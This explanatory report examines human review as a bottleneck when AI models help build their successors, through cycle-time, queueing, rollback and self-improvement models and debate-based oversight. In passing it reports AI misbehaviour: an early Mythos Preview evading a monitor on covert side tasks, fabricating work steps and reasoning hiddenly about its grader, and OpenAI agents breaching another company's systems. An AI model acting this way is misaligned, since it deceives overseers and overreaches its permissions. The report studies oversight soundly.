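# Human review as a bottleneck in accelerating AI research

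## Which checks people make when AI builds AI

AI developers increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. A model may write training code, run experiments and generate part of the training data, while people decide what to build, check the work and approve the result. Human review ranges from reading code changes to deciding whether anyone may use the finished model. Most of these checks can go only as fast as people can read, test and confer.

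Suppose a model writes the code for its successor in four days, and the developer's staff then need four weeks to decide whether they may use that successor. Doubling the model's speed would cut the total only from 32 days to 30. The four days are invented, but weeks of waiting do occur. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its upcoming model. It did not judge the model's safeguards sufficient for release until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Part of that time went into building protections, so the 25 days don't measure review alone. No frontier developer appears to have published the share of a full development cycle that checking takes up. Claims about whether that share is growing, and whether AI systems could safely take over some of the checking,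 therefore rest partly on inference.

### The stages of a generation

A *generation* is one round in which AI systems and people produce, check and start using a successor model. There is little data on what this work involves. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It divides the work roughly by job: research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power, while research engineers write the code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and collect data. The stages below follow the usual order, though testing overlaps with training.

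| Stage | What people check | Faults they hope to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Which problems and experiments deserve computing power | Dead ends |
| Writing code | Each proposed change (code review) | Bugs, security flaws, code that nobody else can follow |
| Running experiments | Whether a result is real and carries over | Flawed measurements, gamed scores, gains that vanish at full scale |
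| Training | Alerts and samples of the model's behaviour | Cheating on tasks, unauthorised access |
| Evaluating | Dangerous-capability tests, alignment audits, outside evaluation | Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks; deception; the developer's own blind spots |
| Approving internal use | Early audit results, then sign-off | A model that could do damage inside the company |
| Releasing | The overall risk assessment, then sign-off | Misuse by customers, harm that the safeguards do not prevent |

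People have kept the most control over the first stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models can find their own method for solving an underspecified engineering problem, but remain well behind people at choosing goals. AI has a larger role in writing and checking code. An automated reviewer built on Claude now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they can merge. Such a reviewer is an *AI checker*, an AI system that examines the work or behaviour of another. Engineers still direct and review much of what Claude writes.

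Reviewers need to look at more than an experiment's score. In one Anthropic project, Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That was the most important fact for building the next model, and a reviewer who looked only at the 97% would have missed it.

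Once training has produced a model worth testing, its capabilities and its tendencies need separate checks. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do if somebody tried to misuse it or if it acted on its own. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published record of the model's tests, describes testing several snapshots from training, including a version without safeguards. Anthropic combined automated tests with attacks by outside experts and with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people at a dangerous task. Alignment audits check whether a model tends to deceive, hide abilities or undermine the controls on it. The Mythos Preview audit took many hundreds of hours of expert time, some of it spent reading transcripts by hand. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control.

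The last step is *sign-off*, when a named person or body decides that work may proceed. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk.

Approval for internal use matters more for the next generation of models than approval for release, though release gets the most public attention. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, and *Claude Mythos Preview*, a third-party guide, dates the system card to 7 April. The model was therefore available inside the company for six weeks before the public record of its tests appeared. A long check before release need not delay the successor, and it gives no protection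 against what the model does in the meantime. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that developers plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Internal use is covered less consistently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies its risk process to models deployed externally but only "in some cases internally".

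### Checks that delay and checks that run alongside

The *cycle time*, from the start of one generation to the start of the next, depends on the *critical path*, the steps that must happen in sequence. A check is on the critical path if the next step cannot begin without its result. If work continues during the check, the check uses staff hours and computing power but causes no delay unless it flags a problem.

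*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI both paused training and expanded automated monitoring in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Over the same period, it expanded a system that monitors models during training. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts it pages staff, who are meant to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes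 roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. Under this system, people make a decision only after an alarm, and training otherwise continues without waiting for them.

Anthropic deliberately added a check that delayed internal use of a new model, Mythos Preview. Staff could previously use a model as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. This time, the company kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen assessments. The team ran them in parallel, so together they took only as long as the slowest one. Research leadership then reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block.

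The 24-hour review found no coherent misaligned goals, and the most concerning behaviour came to light only later, when Anthropic monitored the model at work inside the company. According to Anthropic, the review missed this behaviour because its automated auditor has trouble imitating very long sessions, rare behaviour shows up only in large numbers of transcripts, and a small test group cannot reproduce the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. A longer review would probably have helped with the rare behaviour, but much less with the variety. Monitoring during internal use covered that variety, but by then early versions had already acted. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them on versions before the final one. A check that runs alongside the work can limit damage and inform the next round of training, but it cannot prevent the first bad action.

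Delay also has two measures. *Waiting time* is how long one item sits between submission and verdict, and *throughput* is how many items the reviewers finish per day. If a team can review 100 code changes a day and only 80 arrive, a change may come back the same afternoon. If 120 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after ten days a new change stands behind 200 others, which is two days' work. More reviewers would clear this backlog, but they would do much less to speed up the decision to let a model into internal use. That decision comes up only once or a few times per generation, so there is no queue to clear, and five more officials will not absorb the same evidence five times as fast. Anthropic's report that human code review has become a bottleneck concerns throughput, whereas Astra's weeks of delay were waiting time. Long waits and low throughput can each raise the *review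 share*, the part of the cycle time that human-paced checks on the critical path take up.

### Errors that pass into a successor

A fault in a model that helps to build its successor can pass to that successor through the code the model writes, the data it generates or the grades it gives to other models' answers, whereas a bug in ordinary software mostly stays in the program that contains it. Developers already use models in all three ways. Toner and colleagues describe language models filtering training data and grading solutions on a massive scale, and one company employee who used internal AI tools to make around a thousand new training environments. The training data for Mythos Preview included material that other models had generated.

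The fault is likely to be harder to find a generation later. The successor's behaviour may not show which ancestor or dataset the fault came from, and a closely related model that does some of the checking may share it. The successor may also hide more, with or without anything like an intention to. In the 24-hour test, an early Mythos Preview was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing covert side tasks without a monitor flagging them. It sometimes fabricated steps in its work, and its competence made the fabrications harder to spot, though still detectable. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score it, with no trace of this in its written reasoning. These observations come from one model and its predecessor, so they show how concealment could grow, but not that it has grown over a long series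 of models. Anthropic describes rare misalignment compounding as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood, but only as a scenario.

An AI system might also pass on traits that help people oversee its successors. Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls a system corrigible if it helps people to find out whether they built the right system, to correct their mistakes and to stay informed and in control. Such a system may know its overseers' preferences only approximately, but it can still tell that they would want the approximation to improve, so it would try to build a successor closer to those preferences. A system that merely preserved its own slightly wrong goals would pass on the error, perhaps with further drift. Christiano therefore describes a broad "basin of attraction" in which successive systems can recover from small errors. He presents the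 argument as informal and grants that learned corrigibility may itself be unreliable. The approach also takes time, because people must first establish that a model is close enough to the basin, and somebody must then find and repair the errors that each generation brings. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critical reply, treats the basin as an abstract picture of an engineering loop in which people test for problems, understand them and design fixes. If a successor starts work before anyone has understood its predecessor's fault, the fault can spread before people finish repairing it.

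### Careful developers and their rivals

A *lineage* is a sequence of models in which each helps to build the next. In a *careful lineage*, the developer does not let a successor take over research work until it has passed set checks. This restraint is harder to maintain when other developers are building such systems too. Suppose two developers each need four weeks to produce a successor, and one spends four more weeks on checks while the other spends one. In 40 weeks, the careful developer completes five generations and its rival completes eight. If production takes both only one week, the careful developer completes eight generations and its rival completes twenty. The same checks can therefore put the careful developer much further behind when production speeds up. A lead in generations need not be an equal lead in ability, however, because generations differ in how much they improve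 and all of them need computing power.

Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike losing oversight. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* also describes strong incentives to remove people from the process. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, but the risk of acting alone is real. Companies faced this choice in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the split could put the two companies on different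 release timelines.

Skipping checks does not reliably save time, either. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. OpenAI then had to stop many research workloads and examine them one by one before they could resume, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. A careful developer therefore has reason to keep its checks and look for ways to make them faster. One possible way is to use a *trusted AI checker*, an AI whose reliability and intentions people have tested well enough to rely on its verdicts. The *handover* is the point at which people stop checking a class of work themselves and leave it to such systems.

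## Models of checking time in a speeding research cycle

If AI systems speed up part of the work in each generation while people do the rest at their old pace, the people's part fills more and more of the cycle. The arithmetic behind this is *Amdahl's law*, which engineers use to work out how much one faster component can speed up a whole computer. Suppose that a fraction p of a job's time runs k times faster and the remainder runs as before. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of

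1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

However large k gets, this factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). For example, if one tenth of a job's time stays fixed, the job can run at most ten times faster.

For an AI developer, let A be the days of AI-paced work in the first cycle, H the days of human-paced checks on the critical path, and s the factor by which the AI-paced work shrinks from one generation to the next. After n generations the cycle time is H + A/sⁿ, and the review share is

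H / (H + A/sⁿ).

A rival that skips the checks needs only A/sⁿ days, so the careful developer's cycle is 1 + H × sⁿ/A times as long as the rival's.

In an example with invented numbers, the first research cycle (generation 0) has 150 days of AI-paced work and 30 days of checks. The AI-paced work halves with each generation, while the checks still take 30 days. Checks take up 17% of the first cycle, which lasts 180 days. By generation 4, the AI-paced work takes 9.4 days, and checks take up 76% of a 39.4-day cycle. The careful developer's cycle is 1.2 times as long as that of a rival that skips the checks in generation 0, and 4.2 times as long in generation 4. During the 30 days of checks, the rival completes a fifth of a generation at first and more than three generations by generation 4.

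In this version of the example, something eventually has to stop the rival's cycles from shrinking. Cycles of 150, 75, 37.5 days and so on add up to 300 days, so the rival would otherwise finish an unlimited number of generations by day 300, when the careful developer would still be working on its third.

### A floor that both developers face

Training may not speed up with the rest of the cycle, because it takes a certain time on a given set of chips however quickly anyone writes the code. Suppose training and similar steps add 60 days to every cycle for both the careful developer and the rival. As the time spent on AI-paced work approaches zero, the careful developer's cycle approaches 90 days, including 30 days of review, and the rival's approaches 60. Review then approaches one third of the careful developer's cycle, and that cycle approaches 1.5 times the length of the rival's.

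| Generation | AI-paced work (days) | Review share, no floor | Careful cycle ÷ rival's, no floor | Review share, 60-day floor | Careful cycle ÷ rival's, 60-day floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 17% | 1.2 | 13% | 1.14 |
| 1 | 75 | 29% | 1.4 | 18% | 1.22 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 44% | 1.8 | 24% | 1.31 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 62% | 2.6 | 28% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 76% | 4.2 | 30% | 1.43 |
| Limit | 0 | 100% | unbounded | 33% | 1.5 |

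In the long run the ratio tends to 1 plus the days of checking divided by the days of floor. A 30-day check makes the careful developer's cycle 1.5 times as long if the floor is 60 days, and more than five times as long if the floor is 7 days. Two people who agree about how long checks take can therefore disagree about whether a developer can accept the delay, if one expects training runs to keep taking months and the other expects them to shrink to days.

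*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a period in which AI has fully automated AI research and progress accelerates through better software alone. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, the need to retrain each generation makes this period last about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Forethought concludes that retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it, but calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods.

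The floor may also fall over time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers could keep shortening them. But a developer whose training becomes twice as efficient can either finish in half the time or spend the same number of days on a more capable model. If competition pushes developers towards capability, the floor could remain despite large gains in efficiency. If it pushes them towards short cycles, the careful developer's position moves back towards the no-floor columns of the table.

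In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, gives a more general reason to expect some floor. Two factories with the same equipment can produce twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery have produced only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results. Standard growth models put no limit on this kind of parallel work. They imply that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed, and therefore that enough engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

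Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. The first is *serial depth*, which means that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips therefore allow more runs at once but do not shorten any single run. The second is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. This should be easier for copies of an AI model, which can start with identical knowledge and share their logs, but Trammell expects them to reach a limit too.

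He calls the tools that raise this ceiling *parallelization technology*, and what happens after automation depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep pace with the growing supply of research effort, the usual prediction of explosive progress holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, explosive progress still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

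Trammell's argument is about research, but approving a whole model also involves steps that must happen in order, because somebody has to put the findings together after the tests have finished. Limits on parallel research also help the careful developer relative to its rival, because they slow the rival too.

### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research accelerating until it produces artificial superintelligence at the end of 2027. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), shows what very large speedups would require of the slowest steps. It first estimates how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next with a fixed supply of hardware. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years, and going from there to general superintelligence would take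 another 95. It then estimates how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone: 5 times with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 times with general superintelligence. On these estimates, more than a century of human research would fit into about one year.

The forecast allows for bottlenecks at the first milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments still have to run and people still have to discuss the results. Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone would produce even that fivefold speedup only if coding had originally taken up about 81% of research time, but they also count gains from setting priorities among projects more flexibly.

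Newman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that the later multipliers leave almost no room for a slow step. AI development includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In a comment on the post, Newman imagined 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at its old pace, and the whole process can run at most 100 times faster.

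The AI 2027 team had already argued that gains in one part of research can make up for slowness in another. For example, progress can more than double if AI chooses much better experiments, even if it doesn't speed them up. Newman partly agreed, but doubted that such gains could offset every bottleneck when the forecast speedup is thousands of times.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does everything the best human researcher does, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many copies. Such a system would speed up the hard-to-automate tasks too, even if it were no better at them than people. Greenblatt thought that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be an important bottleneck, but that hard-to-automate tasks could not be one once AI reached that milestone.

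In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. Newman instead placed the difficulty earlier, because a system that can do everything an AI researcher does may take much longer to build. Newman still doubted that AI could produce the forecast speedups with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts.

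Greenblatt's reply applies to tasks that people do because AI cannot yet do them, but not to checks that a developer leaves to people because it does not yet trust the AI. A more capable model does not shorten those checks, and may lengthen them if it is better at hiding its faults. At a speedup of 250 times, a year of research at the old pace takes about 35 hours, and at 2,000 times it takes less than four and a half. A developer that wanted both such speeds and human sign-off would have to get a very large amount of research out of each generation, so that sign-offs were rare, or let work continue while people decided.

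### Checks that grow with the work

The 30-day example has so far kept the amount of checking fixed. That is reasonable for a single decision about a finished model, but the number of code changes and experimental results grows with AI output. If the same staff have to check everything and the load doubles each generation, 30 days of checking become 60, then 120, 240 and 480. The careful developer's cycle shortens from 180 days to 135, then lengthens to 158, 259 and 489 days because the added checking takes more time than faster AI saves.

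Delays build up even before reviewers reach capacity. Suppose a team can review an average of ten items a day, items arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time from submission to verdict, in days, is 1 divided by the difference between ten and the average number of items arriving per day.

| Items arriving per day | Spare capacity per day | Mean time to verdict |
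|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 days |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| 10 or more | none | grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 9.5 to 9.9 a day, an increase of about 4%, makes the wait five times as long. Reviewers need spare capacity to catch up after a busy day or a difficult item, and at 9.9 arrivals they have almost none. A manager who looked only at throughput could miss the problem, because the team would be finishing more items than ever, nearly ten a day.

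The same curve means that a small cut in workload can greatly shorten the wait. If a team that receives 9.9 items a day had a fifth fewer to check, the mean wait would fall from ten days to less than half a day. An AI checker that people trusted with only the simplest changes could therefore remove most of the delay, though it would add computing costs.

Unlike the reviewers in this model, real reviewers may read faster, check samples or approve work they have barely looked at when the queue grows. The delay then stays short but more faults get through, so a stable review time does not prove that review is keeping up. The mean wait can also mislead, because a training run that depends on many separate changes has to wait for the slowest of them, which usually takes much longer than the mean.

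### Checking beside the next generation

A developer could avoid waiting by putting each successor to work immediately and checking it while it helps build the next model. The developer would no longer have a lineage in which each model is checked before it helps build the next, but it would lose time only when a check found a fault.

Suppose that each generation takes 9.4 days to produce, while a full check still takes 30 days. If the check finds a serious fault, a developer that kept working during it will have completed three further generations and begun a fourth, all built with help from the faulty model. If it discards them all and rebuilds the faulty model, it loses 30 days of work plus the rebuilding time. A developer that waited for the result would lose the same amount of time. If the model is sound, however, only the developer that waited loses 30 days.

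If one model in ten has a serious fault, the developer that waits takes an average of (9.4 + 30)/0.9, or about 44 days, per sound generation. The developer that carries on takes an average of (9.4 + 0.1 × 30)/0.9, or about 14 days. Carrying on is always faster unless every model is faulty.

That calculation leaves out the reasons for waiting. Discarded generations use up computing power. Unchecked models may do irreversible damage inside or outside the company. Rolling back also requires records of which code, data and grades each model produced, because a dataset left in place can reintroduce the fault.

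The calculation also assumes that the check finds every fault within 30 days. Some faults appear only in use, as the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview did. The number of generations to undo is roughly the time until somebody notices the fault divided by the cycle time. Suppose somebody notices a fault after a model has been in use for 90 days. If production takes 9.4 days and the developer doesn't wait for checks, nine finished successors descend from the faulty model. If the developer waits 30 days for each check, there are two. If the 60-day floor also applies, there is at most one. A longer cycle therefore gives some protection against faults that the checks miss.

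A compromise is to limit how many unchecked models can work at once. With a limit of one and a 30-day check, a new model can start work at most every 30 days. With a limit of three, one can start every ten days, close to the rate of production, and a fault that the check finds affects at most three working models. But the developer must then run three checks at once, each with its own reviewers and computing power.

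### Delay in a self-improving loop

Counting generations leaves out how much better each one is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the size of the gains as well as the time between them. A mathematical model of this kind can show whether a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next round or fades away. The answer depends on a *reproduction number*, R, much like the number that determines whether an epidemic spreads. Burtsev defines it as

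R = χa/σ,

where a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, improvements amplify.

The speed of amplification also depends on τ, the time between an improvement and its return as better research. Burtsev follows a small lead, ξ, over the course that progress would otherwise have taken. If v is the current pace of progress, the lead changes according to

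ξ′(t) = −vσ ξ(t) + vσR ξ(t − τ).

The negative term wears the lead down, because a more advanced developer faces harder problems. The positive term adds what the developer gains now from the lead it had τ days ago. If the lead grows exponentially at a rate λ, the equation becomes

λ + vσ = vσR e^(−λτ).

Now divide both sides by vσ and let research throughput become very high. The term λ/vσ disappears, which leaves 1 = R e^(−λτ), and so

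λ = ln(R)/τ.

At this limit, a lead multiplies by R once per loop, and more research effort cannot make it grow faster. If R is 2 and the loop takes 10 days, a lead doubles every 10 days. If review adds 30 days to the loop and R stays the same, a lead doubles every 40 days. In those 40 days, a developer with the 10-day loop multiplies its lead by 16.

The full fourfold loss occurs only at very high throughput. If progress instead makes research about 1% harder per day and R is again 2, the equation gives a doubling time of about 83 days with the 10-day loop and 119 days with the 40-day loop. The longer loop cuts the growth rate by only about 30%, because research still takes much of the time.

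The effect of checks also depends on how long the loop was without them. Burtsev's main scenarios use a delay of half a year. Adding 30 days to that would lower the limit by about 14%, which a developer might well accept in order to know what its model does. The same 30 days would lower the limit by a large share only if the rest of the loop were short.

In this model, a longer delay never changes whether improvements amplify, because τ does not appear in R. Review can still change R through χ, which falls if reviewers reject good work along with bad. A review process that discarded half of the usable gains would lower R from 2 to 1 and end the amplification. Good review might instead raise χ by keeping a false result out of the next model. Burtsev notes that a process involving many people can pass on most of its gains if they evaluate and integrate AI work efficiently, and that a highly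 autonomous process can waste its gains if its results fail evaluation.

Two other features of the model make the careful developer's disadvantage smaller than the factor of 16 suggests. Progress gets harder as a line of research nears its limits, so R eventually falls below 1 and the rival's lead stops amplifying until someone finds a new approach. Developers also learn from each other, and improvements that pass between them can amplify across the industry even when no single developer's R exceeds 1. A careful developer may therefore benefit from faster rivals' advances, but its own caution may do little to slow the industry.

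### Human labour as a bottleneck

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to keep accelerating without further growth in human labour or computing power. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Their condition for it is a product of three quantities that has to exceed 1:

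- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more unit of AI capability;
- the increase in capability from a proportional improvement in algorithms.

They set the return to research at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last quantity at about 6.5 points. One more point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by about 15%, since 1/6.5 is roughly 0.15. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

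The actual increase appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

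This comparison is uncertain because the 15% threshold assumes that algorithms improve threefold per year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates from 1.5-fold, for training at small scale, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a model. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The evidence therefore leans against a self-sustaining acceleration so far but does not rule one out.

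Human labour enters the model through the gain in research effort. If AI agents can help with only some parts of research, people become the scarce input and each further gain in capability adds less. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that agents may lack research taste, for example, which is the judgement of what is worth trying. They do not model checking separately, but they expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less where verification is hard, such as designing new architectures. In one version of their model, research has two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together, and AI improves only one. As that process comes to need little compute, improving it further barely reduces the total, as Amdahl's law predicts.

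A shortage of labour is a more serious bottleneck than the fixed delay in Burtsev's model, because it can weaken the feedback until it no longer sustains itself, while a fixed delay only slows the process. Human checks could have either effect. A 30-day approval for each model behaves like a delay, but line-by-line review of everything AI produces behaves like scarce labour, because faster AI produces more to review. A developer might therefore keep the approval and still avoid the worst slowdown by finding another way to review the routine work.

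### Measured and assumed inputs

None of these models is based on a measurement of how long human checks take in a full development cycle, though some of their other inputs have better support.

| Input | Where it matters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Days of AI-paced work and of checks; how fast the work shrinks | Review share | Invented for the example |
| Length of the hardware floor | Long-run ratio between developers | Assumed; Forethought tries 30 and 100 days |
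| Reviewers' load and capacity | Queues | Measured in some software teams, but the ten-a-day queue is invented |
| Chance of a serious fault and time to find it | Rollback | Assumed |
| Loop delay, τ | Speed of amplification | Assumed by Burtsev, mostly at 0.3 to 1 year |
| Reproduction number, R | Whether gains amplify | Not measured; Burtsev varies it |
| Capability gained from better algorithms | 15% threshold | Inferred from public data on training compute |
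| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 15% threshold | Estimated, with wide disagreement |
| Research effort gained per capability point | 9% estimate | Rough calculation from a staff survey |
| Limits on parallel research | Size of the floor | Barely studied, according to Trammell |

Even the better-supported figures rest partly on assumptions and guesses. The value of 6.5 comes from the relation between capability and training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, although there is evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small. They found no public data on the share of AI companies' research budgets spent on running models as researchers, so they had to guess how quickly total research effort has grown.

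The AI 2027 forecast relies still more on judgement. In December 2025 its authors added a disclaimer saying so and published a revised model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how many of them AI could do at each level of computing power. Such forecasts count a task as automated once AI can do it. To cover human checks, they would also need to estimate when developers would be willing to let AI do the checking.

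Trammell suggests an experiment that would narrow one of these gaps. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work on the same research problem for a fixed period, to show when extra agents stop helping. Adding a human reviewer with a fixed number of hours to each group would also show when review starts to hold the agents back. To measure the share of the cycle spent on review, a developer would need to publish the dates on which each model finished training, passed its checks and began research work, and record which steps had to wait. The largest unknowns that Cunningham and colleagues hope companies will resolve are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided and how much AI contributes to technical advances. Data on these would not show how long finished work waits for a person to approve it.

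## Theory of covering more AI work with limited human judgement

If AI output keeps growing and the number of reviewers does not, each hour of human judgement has to cover more work. Theorists have proposed several ways to do this, from debates between AI systems to random sampling. Judging whether any of these methods would keep a careful developer's costs in proportion to the work first requires a definition of "in proportion".

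Let Pₙ be the cost of producing the work of generation n, Cₙ the cost of checking it, and hₙ the hours that people spend on the checks. Checking has *proportional cost* if there are fixed limits c and h such that, in every generation,

Cₙ/Pₙ ≤ c and hₙ ≤ h.

The limit c applies to the *checking overhead*, the cost of checking divided by the cost of producing the work checked. The limit h keeps human time from growing with output. A developer can meet one limit and break the other. If it hires ten times as many reviewers to check ten times as much work, its overhead stays level but its human hours grow tenfold. Leaving all the checking to AI keeps human hours level, but the overhead rises if each unit of work needs more and more computing power to check.

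Neither limit covers delay. A check that always takes 30 days can meet both and still take up a growing share of each cycle as cycles get shorter. To keep the delay in proportion, the wait has to shrink along with the rest of the cycle, or people have to do their checking while other work continues. By contrast, on a fixed supply of chips, monitoring that adds 20% to the computing required, as OpenAI's roughly does, makes the work take at most about 20% longer, whether a cycle lasts 180 days or ten.

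A developer can also meet both limits by checking badly, so the limits are useful only alongside a fixed standard, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a serious fault reaches the successor.

### Debate between AI systems

One proposal is to have people judge an argument about a piece of work instead of reviewing all of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training two AI agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. The agents take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

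*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One agent writes a large code change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coding agent traces the function step by step. The reviewing agent challenges a single step, a call to a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

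Irving and colleagues tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, replacing the human judge with a simple classifier that received only six pixels of each image. When two agents competed to convince the classifier, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. A judge who reads answers directly can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, while debate between perfect players can settle problems in PSPACE, which seems to be far larger. One PSPACE problem is whether a player can force a win in a board game of limited length. There are too many lines of play to write out, but each debater can choose its best moves, and the judge needs to see only how that one game ends. However, perfect play may require unlimited computing power, so the result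 did not show that real AI systems could argue the honest side.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which call for human judgement. One debater writes out all the steps, the other names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other, which cannot coordinate their answers. The paper proved that the number of human judgements then stays constant however large T becomes. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

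The overhead grows with log T, where T is the number of steps the task takes without a debate. If a task grows from a million steps to a billion, log T rises by 50%. Strictly, no fixed limit c exists, but the overhead grows slowly enough that a developer might not mind.

Human judges also disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The theory accounts for this with a number K, which measures how much small shifts in people's judgements can change the final result. For example, a debater reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters look at that study, and the debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of human judgements grows with K², and the honest debater's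 work grows with K² × T log T. K stays small if no single study can change the conclusion much. In the worst case, K grows in line with T, and debate no longer saves any human work.

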